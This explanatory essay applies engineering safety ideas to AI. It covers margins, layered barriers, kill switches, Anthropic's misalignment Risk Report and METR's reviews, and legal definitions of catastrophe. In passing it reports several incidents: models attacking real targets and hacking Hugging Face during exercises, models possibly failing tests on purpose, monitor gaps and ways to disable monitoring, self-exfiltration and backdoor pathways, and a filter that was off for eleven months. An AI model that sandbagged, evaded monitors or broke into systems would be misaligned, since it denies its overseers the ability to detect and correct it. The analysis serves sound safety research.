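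Neither version has a safety margin like the extra strength built into a bridge. B's error rate is still twice the lowest possible rate of 4%, and even 4% may be too high for newborns. The developer also needs data on newborns to estimate that 4%, and a shortage of such data was the original problem.

Varshney describes another kind of safety factor, a limit on how much higher the risk of harm may be for a protected group than for other people. The newborns in the earlier example faced a hundred times the average patient's risk, so the hospital agent would fail any reasonable limit, no matter how low its total harm was.

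### Stopping short of the feared capability

Developers can also leave a margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires such safeguards even during development. If a developer sets a threshold like this below the level it considers dangerous, it has time to act before a model reaches that level.

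The European Union requires a margin of this kind from developers who sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The first is the source of the risk, since a model may become more capable after its assessment. The second is the assessment itself, since testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. The third is the safeguards, which people may get around,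 switch off or subvert.

Suppose experts would worry about a model that scored 80 out of 100 on a virology test. The developer retests its model every six months, and updates add about two points a month, so the model could gain 12 points between tests. Testers may also have underestimated it by ten points. The safety margin is therefore 22 points, and the developer should act when the model scores 58. It isn't obvious how to convert the third area, the chance that a safeguard fails, into points on the test.

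The Code calls for "appropriate" margins but doesn't set a number, which leaves developers a lot of freedom. It could hardly require something like Wöhler's factor of 2, because nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be half as capable as a dangerous one. But developers do have to report their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for them would no longer hold, and regulators can at least compare the reports.

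A margin also shrinks if the developer moves the threshold towards the feared level. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The old threshold may have been in the wrong place, but if a model that significantly helps attackers is still something to fear, Anthropic has given up some of its margin.

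Outsiders often can't tell how much margin a developer has left. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the assessors found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide.

### How much a second barrier adds

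A barrier is a measure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. Sweden's plan for nuclear waste uses several barriers. The waste goes into a copper canister surrounded by clay, deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. If the copper fails for a reason that nobody included in the risk calculation, the clay may still hold the waste. That is a reason to have the whole series of barriers, even though Hansson says it is unnecessary by the usual standards of risk assessment.

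Whether a second barrier helps much depends on why the first one fails. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both. If p is the failure rate of each barrier and s is the share of failures with a common cause, then

P(both fail) = sp + ((1 − s)p)²

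which gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 900. Almost all of that comes from the common cause. A third barrier with the same weakness would only improve the figure to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would improve it to about 1 in 1,700, without any new barrier.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's "defense in depth". OpenAI keeps models in sealed environments during research, tests and monitors the models its staff use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. This list doesn't show how likely the layers are to fail together. If a chatbot and the filter that checks its answers come from the same underlying model, a request disguised as a scene from a novel may fool both.

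Common causes of failure are easy to miss because having many copies of something feels safe. OpenAI runs hundreds of server clusters around the world, but on December 11, 2024, all its services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. OpenAI caused this with a single change, installing new monitoring software across its systems to make them more reliable (OpenAI, 2024).

Attackers make matters worse because they can keep trying. Even if two filters fail independently and together let through only one dangerous request in 10,000, someone who sends 10,000 different versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An engineer who calculates how often barriers fail in ordinary use will therefore underestimate how often they fail against attackers. Limiting each user's attempts would help, as long as attackers can't open new accounts.

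### Eleven months without a filter

Calculations like these also assume that the barriers are in place. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

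A single setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers see the conversations and notice that the blocking was off. Outside vendors were supposed to vet the contractors, but Anthropic concluded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

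The review is fairly reassuring about what happened, although staff would not have seen a dangerous conversation that Claude failed to flag. It is less reassuring that Anthropic did not consider the platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, while the gap was still open. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

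A small gap in a safeguard's coverage can make it much less effective. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the dangerous requests it screens, and 1% of all traffic bypasses it. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic, about 2% get through, twice the classifier's miss rate. If the people who want dangerous help learn about the unprotected route, nearly all of them get that help.

An easy precaution against this kind of failure is to send a harmless test request, one that the classifier should block, through every route every day. Passing the test wouldn't show that the classifier is good, but a missing classifier would fail it, so a single test on the contractor platforms in May 2025 would have revealed the gap.

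### Stopping safely

Train drivers have to keep hold of a "dead man's handle". If a driver falls asleep or collapses, their grip loosens and the train brakes. An alarm protects people only if it works, whereas with the handle, the failure itself triggers the protection. When Anthropic's classifier wasn't running, by contrast, conversations went ahead. A system designed like the handle would have withheld each answer until the classifier approved it.

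A model that sorts cases into categories can fail safely by passing a case to a person instead of answering, which Varshney calls the "reject option". Developers usually trigger it when the model's confidence is low, but this misses unfamiliar cases where the model is wrong with high confidence. He recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features. This works only if there are few enough of them to review carefully. If the agent passes on 2% of 10,000 daily orders, the pharmacist has 200 to read, but at 20% she has 2,000 and will probably start approving them without proper review.

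OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring system sends the Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, arises because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time. If the Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns, on the same principle as a dead man's handle.

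The 35 seconds start at the decision, not at the misbehaviour. Monitors can pause a job themselves if the risk looks serious. Otherwise, people may need time to investigate. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. An agent that took one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time. Halting its output wouldn't undo those actions, and might not stop a program it had started on somebody else's computer.

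Stopping a research job mostly wastes time and money, but stopping an agent in a hospital can kill patients. Suppose the agent adjusts the drips of 40 patients in intensive care, and a sudden halt gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying while nurses work out what the agent was doing. Each halt causes 0.04 expected deaths, so two false alarms a year cause 0.08. If the faults that a halt would catch cause only 0.02 deaths a year, the patients are better off without the automatic stop. With trained staff standing by, the chance of death might fall to 1 in 100,000 per patient, and two false alarms would cause only 0.0008 expected deaths.

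Engineers have to work out which state is safe before they build a system that fails into it. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but not for an aircraft in flight. A chatbot's refusal to discuss overdoses is safe when a poisoner is asking, but dangerous when a parent needs to know what to do about a child who has swallowed tablets. OpenAI's system covers research, and the company has separate arrangements for shutting down customer services. A hospital that relied on those services would need its own plan for an outage as long as the one in December 2024.

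### When protection invites more danger

People may respond to better protection by taking more risks. Hansson mentions drivers who went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes. Similarly, if a new check halves deaths per order, a hospital director might give the agent four times as many orders, and twice as many patients would then die from its mistakes.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne take this worry much further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so a bystander who hands it over may turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety measures for AI could work the same way, on four assumptions:

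1. AI will certainly fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, they should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

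The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose AI would kill 10,000 people if it failed now, and a million if safety measures postponed the failure. If the measures have a probability q of preventing failure permanently, the expected deaths with them are (1 − q) × 1,000,000, which is less than 10,000 only if q is above 99%. If the later failure would be only twice as bad, q would have to be above 50%.

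Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and devices. They also think near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while great power can do enormous damage even when used at random. AI might help design safeguards, but if its power to protect and its power to harm grow together, the power to harm will sooner or later briefly exceed the power to protect.

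People could instead put a net under the climber, so that falling from higher up need not do more harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people would make the net, and that limiting the damage may also delay failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that adding handles to the rock, which would make falls both rarer and less harmful, could be a great idea.

It may also be a mistake to look only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist is going to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first attack to succeed will be a bigger one, but of course they should still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree that they should. They think AI is different because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless. A small early disaster might prevent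 a large one, and AI that seems safe might attract money that makes the catastrophe happen sooner.

Their argument against chalk works, but many of the engineers' methods are not much like it. A developer that holds a model back because it has come too close to a feared capability is limiting how high the climber goes. With several barriers, such as the two valves at the power station, engineers can also learn from a failure that kills nobody. And a climber who doubts her grip can come down, so whether she is certain to fall depends partly on whether people insist on making AI ever more powerful.

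The argument is stronger when a safeguard is what allows a developer to release a model. OpenAI allows itself to deploy a model with High capability once safeguards have reduced the risks enough, so better safeguards lead to the release of models that would be more dangerous without them. This can be a reasonable trade-off if the safeguards work and the models do a lot of good. But if a developer releases a model because it has a filter, and then doesn't notice that the filter isn't running, it exposes people to a danger they wouldn't otherwise have faced.

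## How AI developers define safety and what they claim

A developer that relies on filters, monitors and margins has to convince outsiders that they are good enough. One of the most detailed public attempts is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* from August 2026, which covers the company's models as of July 15. It considers three ways the models might contribute to a catastrophe: misalignment, the automation of research and development, and help with making chemical or biological weapons. The misalignment section presents Anthropic's argument as a sum of expected harms.

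### Anthropic's sum

Anthropic defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from "misaligned computations", counting only the harm that its safeguards would not prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence a model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so scheming inside the network counts even if the answer looks harmless.

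Anthropic's sum leaves out honest mistakes, such as a death caused when the hospital agent misreads a patient's weight and orders ten times the correct dose. Carelessness can also lead to misalignment, a point the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz passes on from the researcher Nate Soares in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For example, a well-meaning agent might launch a hundred copies of itself with sloppy instructions, and some of the copies might then pursue ends that nobody wanted.

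The total has three parts:

risk = covered + uncovered + engineered

The covered part is harm from misalignment that arises by accident in training and acts through one of eight pathways. Anthropic's pathways fall into four pairs:

- A model holds back effort on safety research, or actively undermines it.
- It plants backdoors in code, or poisons the training data of future models.
- It copies itself to outside computers, or keeps running inside Anthropic without permission.
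- It undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

The uncovered part is harm from accidental misalignment that arises in any other way. The engineered part comes from misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately put into a model.

Anthropic divides the covered part again. Some misalignment is known, because the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across many kinds of input, or context-dependent, appearing in circumstances so narrow that tests could miss it. For each kind,

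expected harm = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, and U is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic rates these factors in words:

| Misalignment | P | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
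| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with H | P × H is low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, which are true but useful only to someone who can measure the terms. Verbal estimates such as "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied. Still, the formulas make it much easier to see which claims the conclusion depends on.

### From known misbehaviour to sabotage

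In Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little catastrophic harm. Its models have misbehaved, but it thinks they were mostly trying too hard to finish a task. The claim needed updating because, ten days after the date the report covers, Claude Mythos 5 began attacking real targets during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

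Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons. Earlier models with similar training didn't show it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice. The training process seems unlikely to have produced it, and the company's tests would probably have found it. Anthropic became less sure of the second reason after OpenAI's models hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. Mowshowitz accepts the claim but worries that a developer that knows what its tests measure will gradually train its models to pass them. Claude raised the same concern in its review of the argument, which Anthropic included in the report.

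Anthropic is less confident about Claim 4, which concerns context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction between this and the other kind of misalignment offers little comfort. The context that triggers misbehaviour could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a lot. Tests would then miss the most dangerous cases. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

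For Claim 5, Anthropic mainly argues that a model would give itself away. To do serious harm from inside the company, it would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where monitors are looking, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would respond. If monitors catch each attempt with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one in ten is

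1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The chance is 20% for a model that tries only once, and far below 89% for a model that makes all ten attempts in places that aren't monitored. Anthropic admits that a model with enough understanding of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to guess the most important weaknesses, it didn't mention these. Neither did Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally.

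According to Mowshowitz, staff read about 50 suspicious cases a week. A second stage of filtering keeps the number this low by reducing false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also removed most of the real ones. The monitors skip any step in which a model uses no tools, so they would probably miss a model that was only trying to persuade an employee to do something.

In Claim 6, Anthropic says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, because people don't guard against misalignment they haven't noticed. His objection shows why P and U can't be estimated separately. Suppose P is 1 in 1,000 and H is a million deaths. If safeguards usually prevent 90% of the harm, the expected harm is 100 deaths. But if the misalignment exists and has gone unnoticed, the monitors have already failed once.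 If the safeguards would then prevent only 10% of the harm, the expected harm is 900 deaths.

Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic thinks that a capable backdoor would be hard to hide and that few people who could build one would want a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone could tamper with a model for a modest purpose and cause something much worse than they intended.

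### Whether a model could hide what it can do

The most important claim is Claim 1, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which are abilities they could use to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Most of the other claims involve looking for evidence of misalignment and finding none, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left evidence to find. Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, the argument as a whole can't be more than 95% reliable, however many other claims Anthropic adds.

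Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly when researchers ask them to reason without writing their reasoning down, leave incriminating thoughts out of what they write, disguise their actions or misbehave selectively. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts the value of this evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and fail on purpose.

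How much deliberate failure matters depends on how often a model with strong covert capabilities would fail tests on purpose. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model has such capabilities, and that a model without them fails the tests 95% of the time. If a model with them would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the assessor's estimate to about 0.6%. If it would deliberately fail half the time, the estimate falls only to about 5.5%.

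Anthropic can reply that hiding an ability takes skill. Weaker models could hardly have faked their failures, and if covert skills grow gradually, testers should see them before models become good enough to hide them. This seems to me the best argument for Claim 1, but it depends on gradual growth, and Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

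### Whether eight pathways are enough

Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", concerns u, the term in the sum for failures missing from the list. Anthropic calls u low. Its argument is essentially that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways.

Mowshowitz rejects the claim. He finds the list useful, but says that dealing with the eight dangers would be good evidence about others only if the eight were a "held out test set", the machine learning term for examples that a developer keeps out of training. Anthropic chose its pathways first and then built defences against them, so success against those eight wouldn't be good evidence about other dangers.

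The definitions make the problem harder to see. Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" only if it could contribute to a priority pathway, so misalignment that could cause a catastrophe by another route doesn't count as severe. It is part of the risk that the priority pathways don't cover, and only Claim 7 supports the view that this risk is small.

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of the list. Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises were treating the break-ins as part of the exercise. They weren't sabotaging research, escaping or influencing a government. Mowshowitz says that much of the damage in the events leading up to the Hugging Face hack was also incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. Although none of this was a catastrophe, and so arguably doesn't belong on a list of routes to one, incidental damage could be much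 worse with a more capable model. Comparing the list with one that a second team made independently would be better evidence for Claim 7.

### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had chosen the higher rating because it was more uncertain overall.

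A Bayesian could explain this with the formula for argument error. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. With a 1% chance of an error in the argument, the total risk is about 11 in 100,000. If the incidents raise that chance to 3%, the total becomes about 31 in 100,000. The risk has nearly tripled even though the assessment of each claim in the argument is unchanged. On this reading, "low" is the more accurate estimate, and "very low" followed only for people who assumed the argument was sound.

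Anthropic could also mean, as Aven does, that uncertainty is itself part of risk. But that doesn't fit its own definition of risk as expected harm, which has no separate term for uncertainty. It may instead have kept its estimate unchanged and chosen a more cautious word.

Outsiders can't tell which of these Anthropic did, because it has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Mowshowitz calls the result "kind of vibey" and would lean towards "medium". He also notices that the old rating is inconsistent with Anthropic's own sum. If the engineered part is low, as in Claim 8, the total can't be very low, since a total is at least as large as any of its parts. The increase was justified, but without numbers it is more like a change of label than a calculation. A developer could fix this by publishing even a rough range for each rating, along with its own estimate of the probability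 that the argument is wrong.

### What METR concluded

In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

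These two verdicts are compatible. A doctor can think a patient probably doesn't have cancer and still say the scan was too blurred to rule it out. The difference matters more for AI models than for most patients, because the main reason for the reassuring verdict is that the models have limited capabilities, and developers are trying to make them more capable.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

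METR had more access when it studied the risk that AI will automate AI research. Anthropic most fears a feedback loop that multiplies effective progress by between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. It set its threshold far lower, at a doubling of the pace of progress, to provide an early warning. Anthropic also tests whether models can find the causes of problems that its researchers have solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

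In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold can be crossed while the risk is still low. The warning is useless, though, if the developer dismisses it every time. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic is also losing its ability to measure how close its models are to being dangerous. Axios reported that Anthropic told readers it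 was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

Most people can't check METR's reasoning either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers under study, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons.

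In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is premature to talk about verifying developers' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would rather see developers and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators. By that standard, Anthropic's report is a partial success. Despite his objections, Mowshowitz is grateful for the report because it contains alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. The company's openness slightly reassured him, but its arguments for low risk were weaker than he had expected and made him a little less confident that the risk was low.

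### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers mostly organise their policies around what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of these policies share, such as conditions for halting development and tests designed not to underestimate a model's abilities.

OpenAI built its Preparedness Framework around severe harm, which the 2025 version defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks from High and Critical capabilities, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for what is sufficient. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Habli argues that the people affected should help decide what is acceptable,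 but this arrangement gives them no part in the decision.

OpenAI does let doubt change its decisions. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. A model with these abilities can, given the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, concluded that Astra did have them. Requiring a developer to rule out a danger is much stricter than requiring it to judge that the model is probably safe. A developer that had used the looser test might have released Astra weeks earlier with weaker safeguards.

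Capability thresholds identify hazards, but OpenAI usually responds by adding safeguards and leaving the capability in place. Its clearest step towards removing a hazard came after the Hugging Face incident, which showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. By November, OpenAI was running its most advanced training without live internet access. It was also monitoring all internal use of models with tools, which might reveal failures that nobody had listed. The company wants structured safety documentation before any such training run continues, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

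Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) similarly sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews whether it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, which again it doesn't define with a number. It also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to allow for progress between tests.

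For misalignment, Google DeepMind asks whether a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. This is close to Anthropic's Claim 1, but with the burden of proof reversed. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack such abilities, while Google DeepMind says it needs further precautions once it can no longer rule them out. The two approaches may be equivalent in practice, because someone at Google DeepMind has to decide when a possibility is remote enough to rule out.

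### Legal definitions of catastrophe

California and the European Union have written their own definitions into law. OpenAI has a second document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and warns that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can therefore judge the same model against two definitions of catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

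SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of the harm the hospital agent could do. If the agent runs in 1,000 hospitals and kills one patient a year in each, 1,000 people die every year, but no single incident kills more than 50. If it instead wrongly raises the dose limits for a whole hospital and 60 patients die, that probably wouldn't qualify either, because an unintentional error isn't murder and the agent hasn't escaped anyone's control. Other laws may cover both cases, but a developer could truthfully report that the agent poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though no hospital director would call it safe.

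SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their own risk thresholds and follow it, but the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, although developers must report certain serious incidents after they happen. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that called its model safe on evidence it knew to be poor might not qualify for that exception.

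The EU's AI Act uses the broader idea of "systemic risk", which covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole from the most capable general-purpose models. A thousand deaths across a thousand hospitals could count. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and to search for others. Signatories decide what level of risk is acceptable, but they have to include a safety margin.

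The Code also comes closest to the engineers' concepts. It requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and its examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, which can remove a hazard. But it contains no instruction to try removing hazards first, which Kletz would have advised.

| | Harm that counts | What is acceptable | Doubt | Unforeseen failures | Removing hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
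| Anthropic's Risk Report | Catastrophes in three areas | A rating in words | Can raise the rating | Claim 7 | Small role in the misalignment argument |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or comparable economic damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | Delayed Astra | Monitoring, under newer policies | No live internet in advanced training, under newer policies |
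| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe harm in named areas | A manageable level | Alert thresholds | Little beyond the named areas | Mostly safeguards and security |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The developer decides | No misleading statements | Outside the definition | No requirement |
| EU Code | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | The developer decides, with a margin | Part of the margin | Open-ended tests | Data filtering as an option |

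None of the five would support a claim that the hospital agent is safe for patients. They concern catastrophes or very large-scale harm, so a developer could satisfy all of them without saying anything about wrong doses.

### A safe model and a safe company

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

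The statement doesn't contradict METR's best guess that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The signers are worried about what Anthropic will build and whether it would stop in time, and a report on the models of July 15 can't settle either question. Similarly, an airline whose aircraft are all in good condition may have decided to halve its inspections next year. Passengers who fly today are safe, but the airline isn't, because its decision will make later flights dangerous.

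A company's habits also affect how safe its current models are. Anthropic's filter against biological weapons was off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, while other customers used the same models with the filter on. Someone who assesses a model therefore also has to assess the people who run its safeguards. But even a careful company can build something dangerous if nobody knows how to make it safe.

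A thousand signatures show that many people, some of them experts, hold an opinion, but they don't measure anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. Much of the company's defence is comparative. Its Risk Report estimates both the danger its models pose on their own and the danger they add given that other developers' models exist. If five chemical plants already stand beside a town, a sixth with better valves may add little to the risk, and may even lead the others to improve, but the people in the town still aren't safe. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of the leading developers could therefore consistently sign the statement.

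## What an argument that an AI system is safe must show

Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment work much like a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Aircraft makers, carmakers and hospitals later adopted them. The regulator sets a goal instead of detailed rules, and the company has to argue that its system meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to explore how AI developers could make safety cases.

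### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the main claim is that a developer can take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. Three narrower claims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. The times for these steps add up to seven days only if staff go straight from one step to the next, so this assumption becomes a separate claim. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure.

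Engineers call a doubt that could overturn part of the argument a "defeater". There are three main types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, the last shutdown took nine days.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps the person who timed the test stopped the clock early.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The test may have gone well only because nobody was under pressure.

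Someone who sees only the test result can easily miss an undercutting defeater, because the result itself is accurate.

### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could use into four types:

- Inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Testers list ways it might do so, design stand-in tasks that should be easier, and show that the model fails them even after extra training.
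- Control: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

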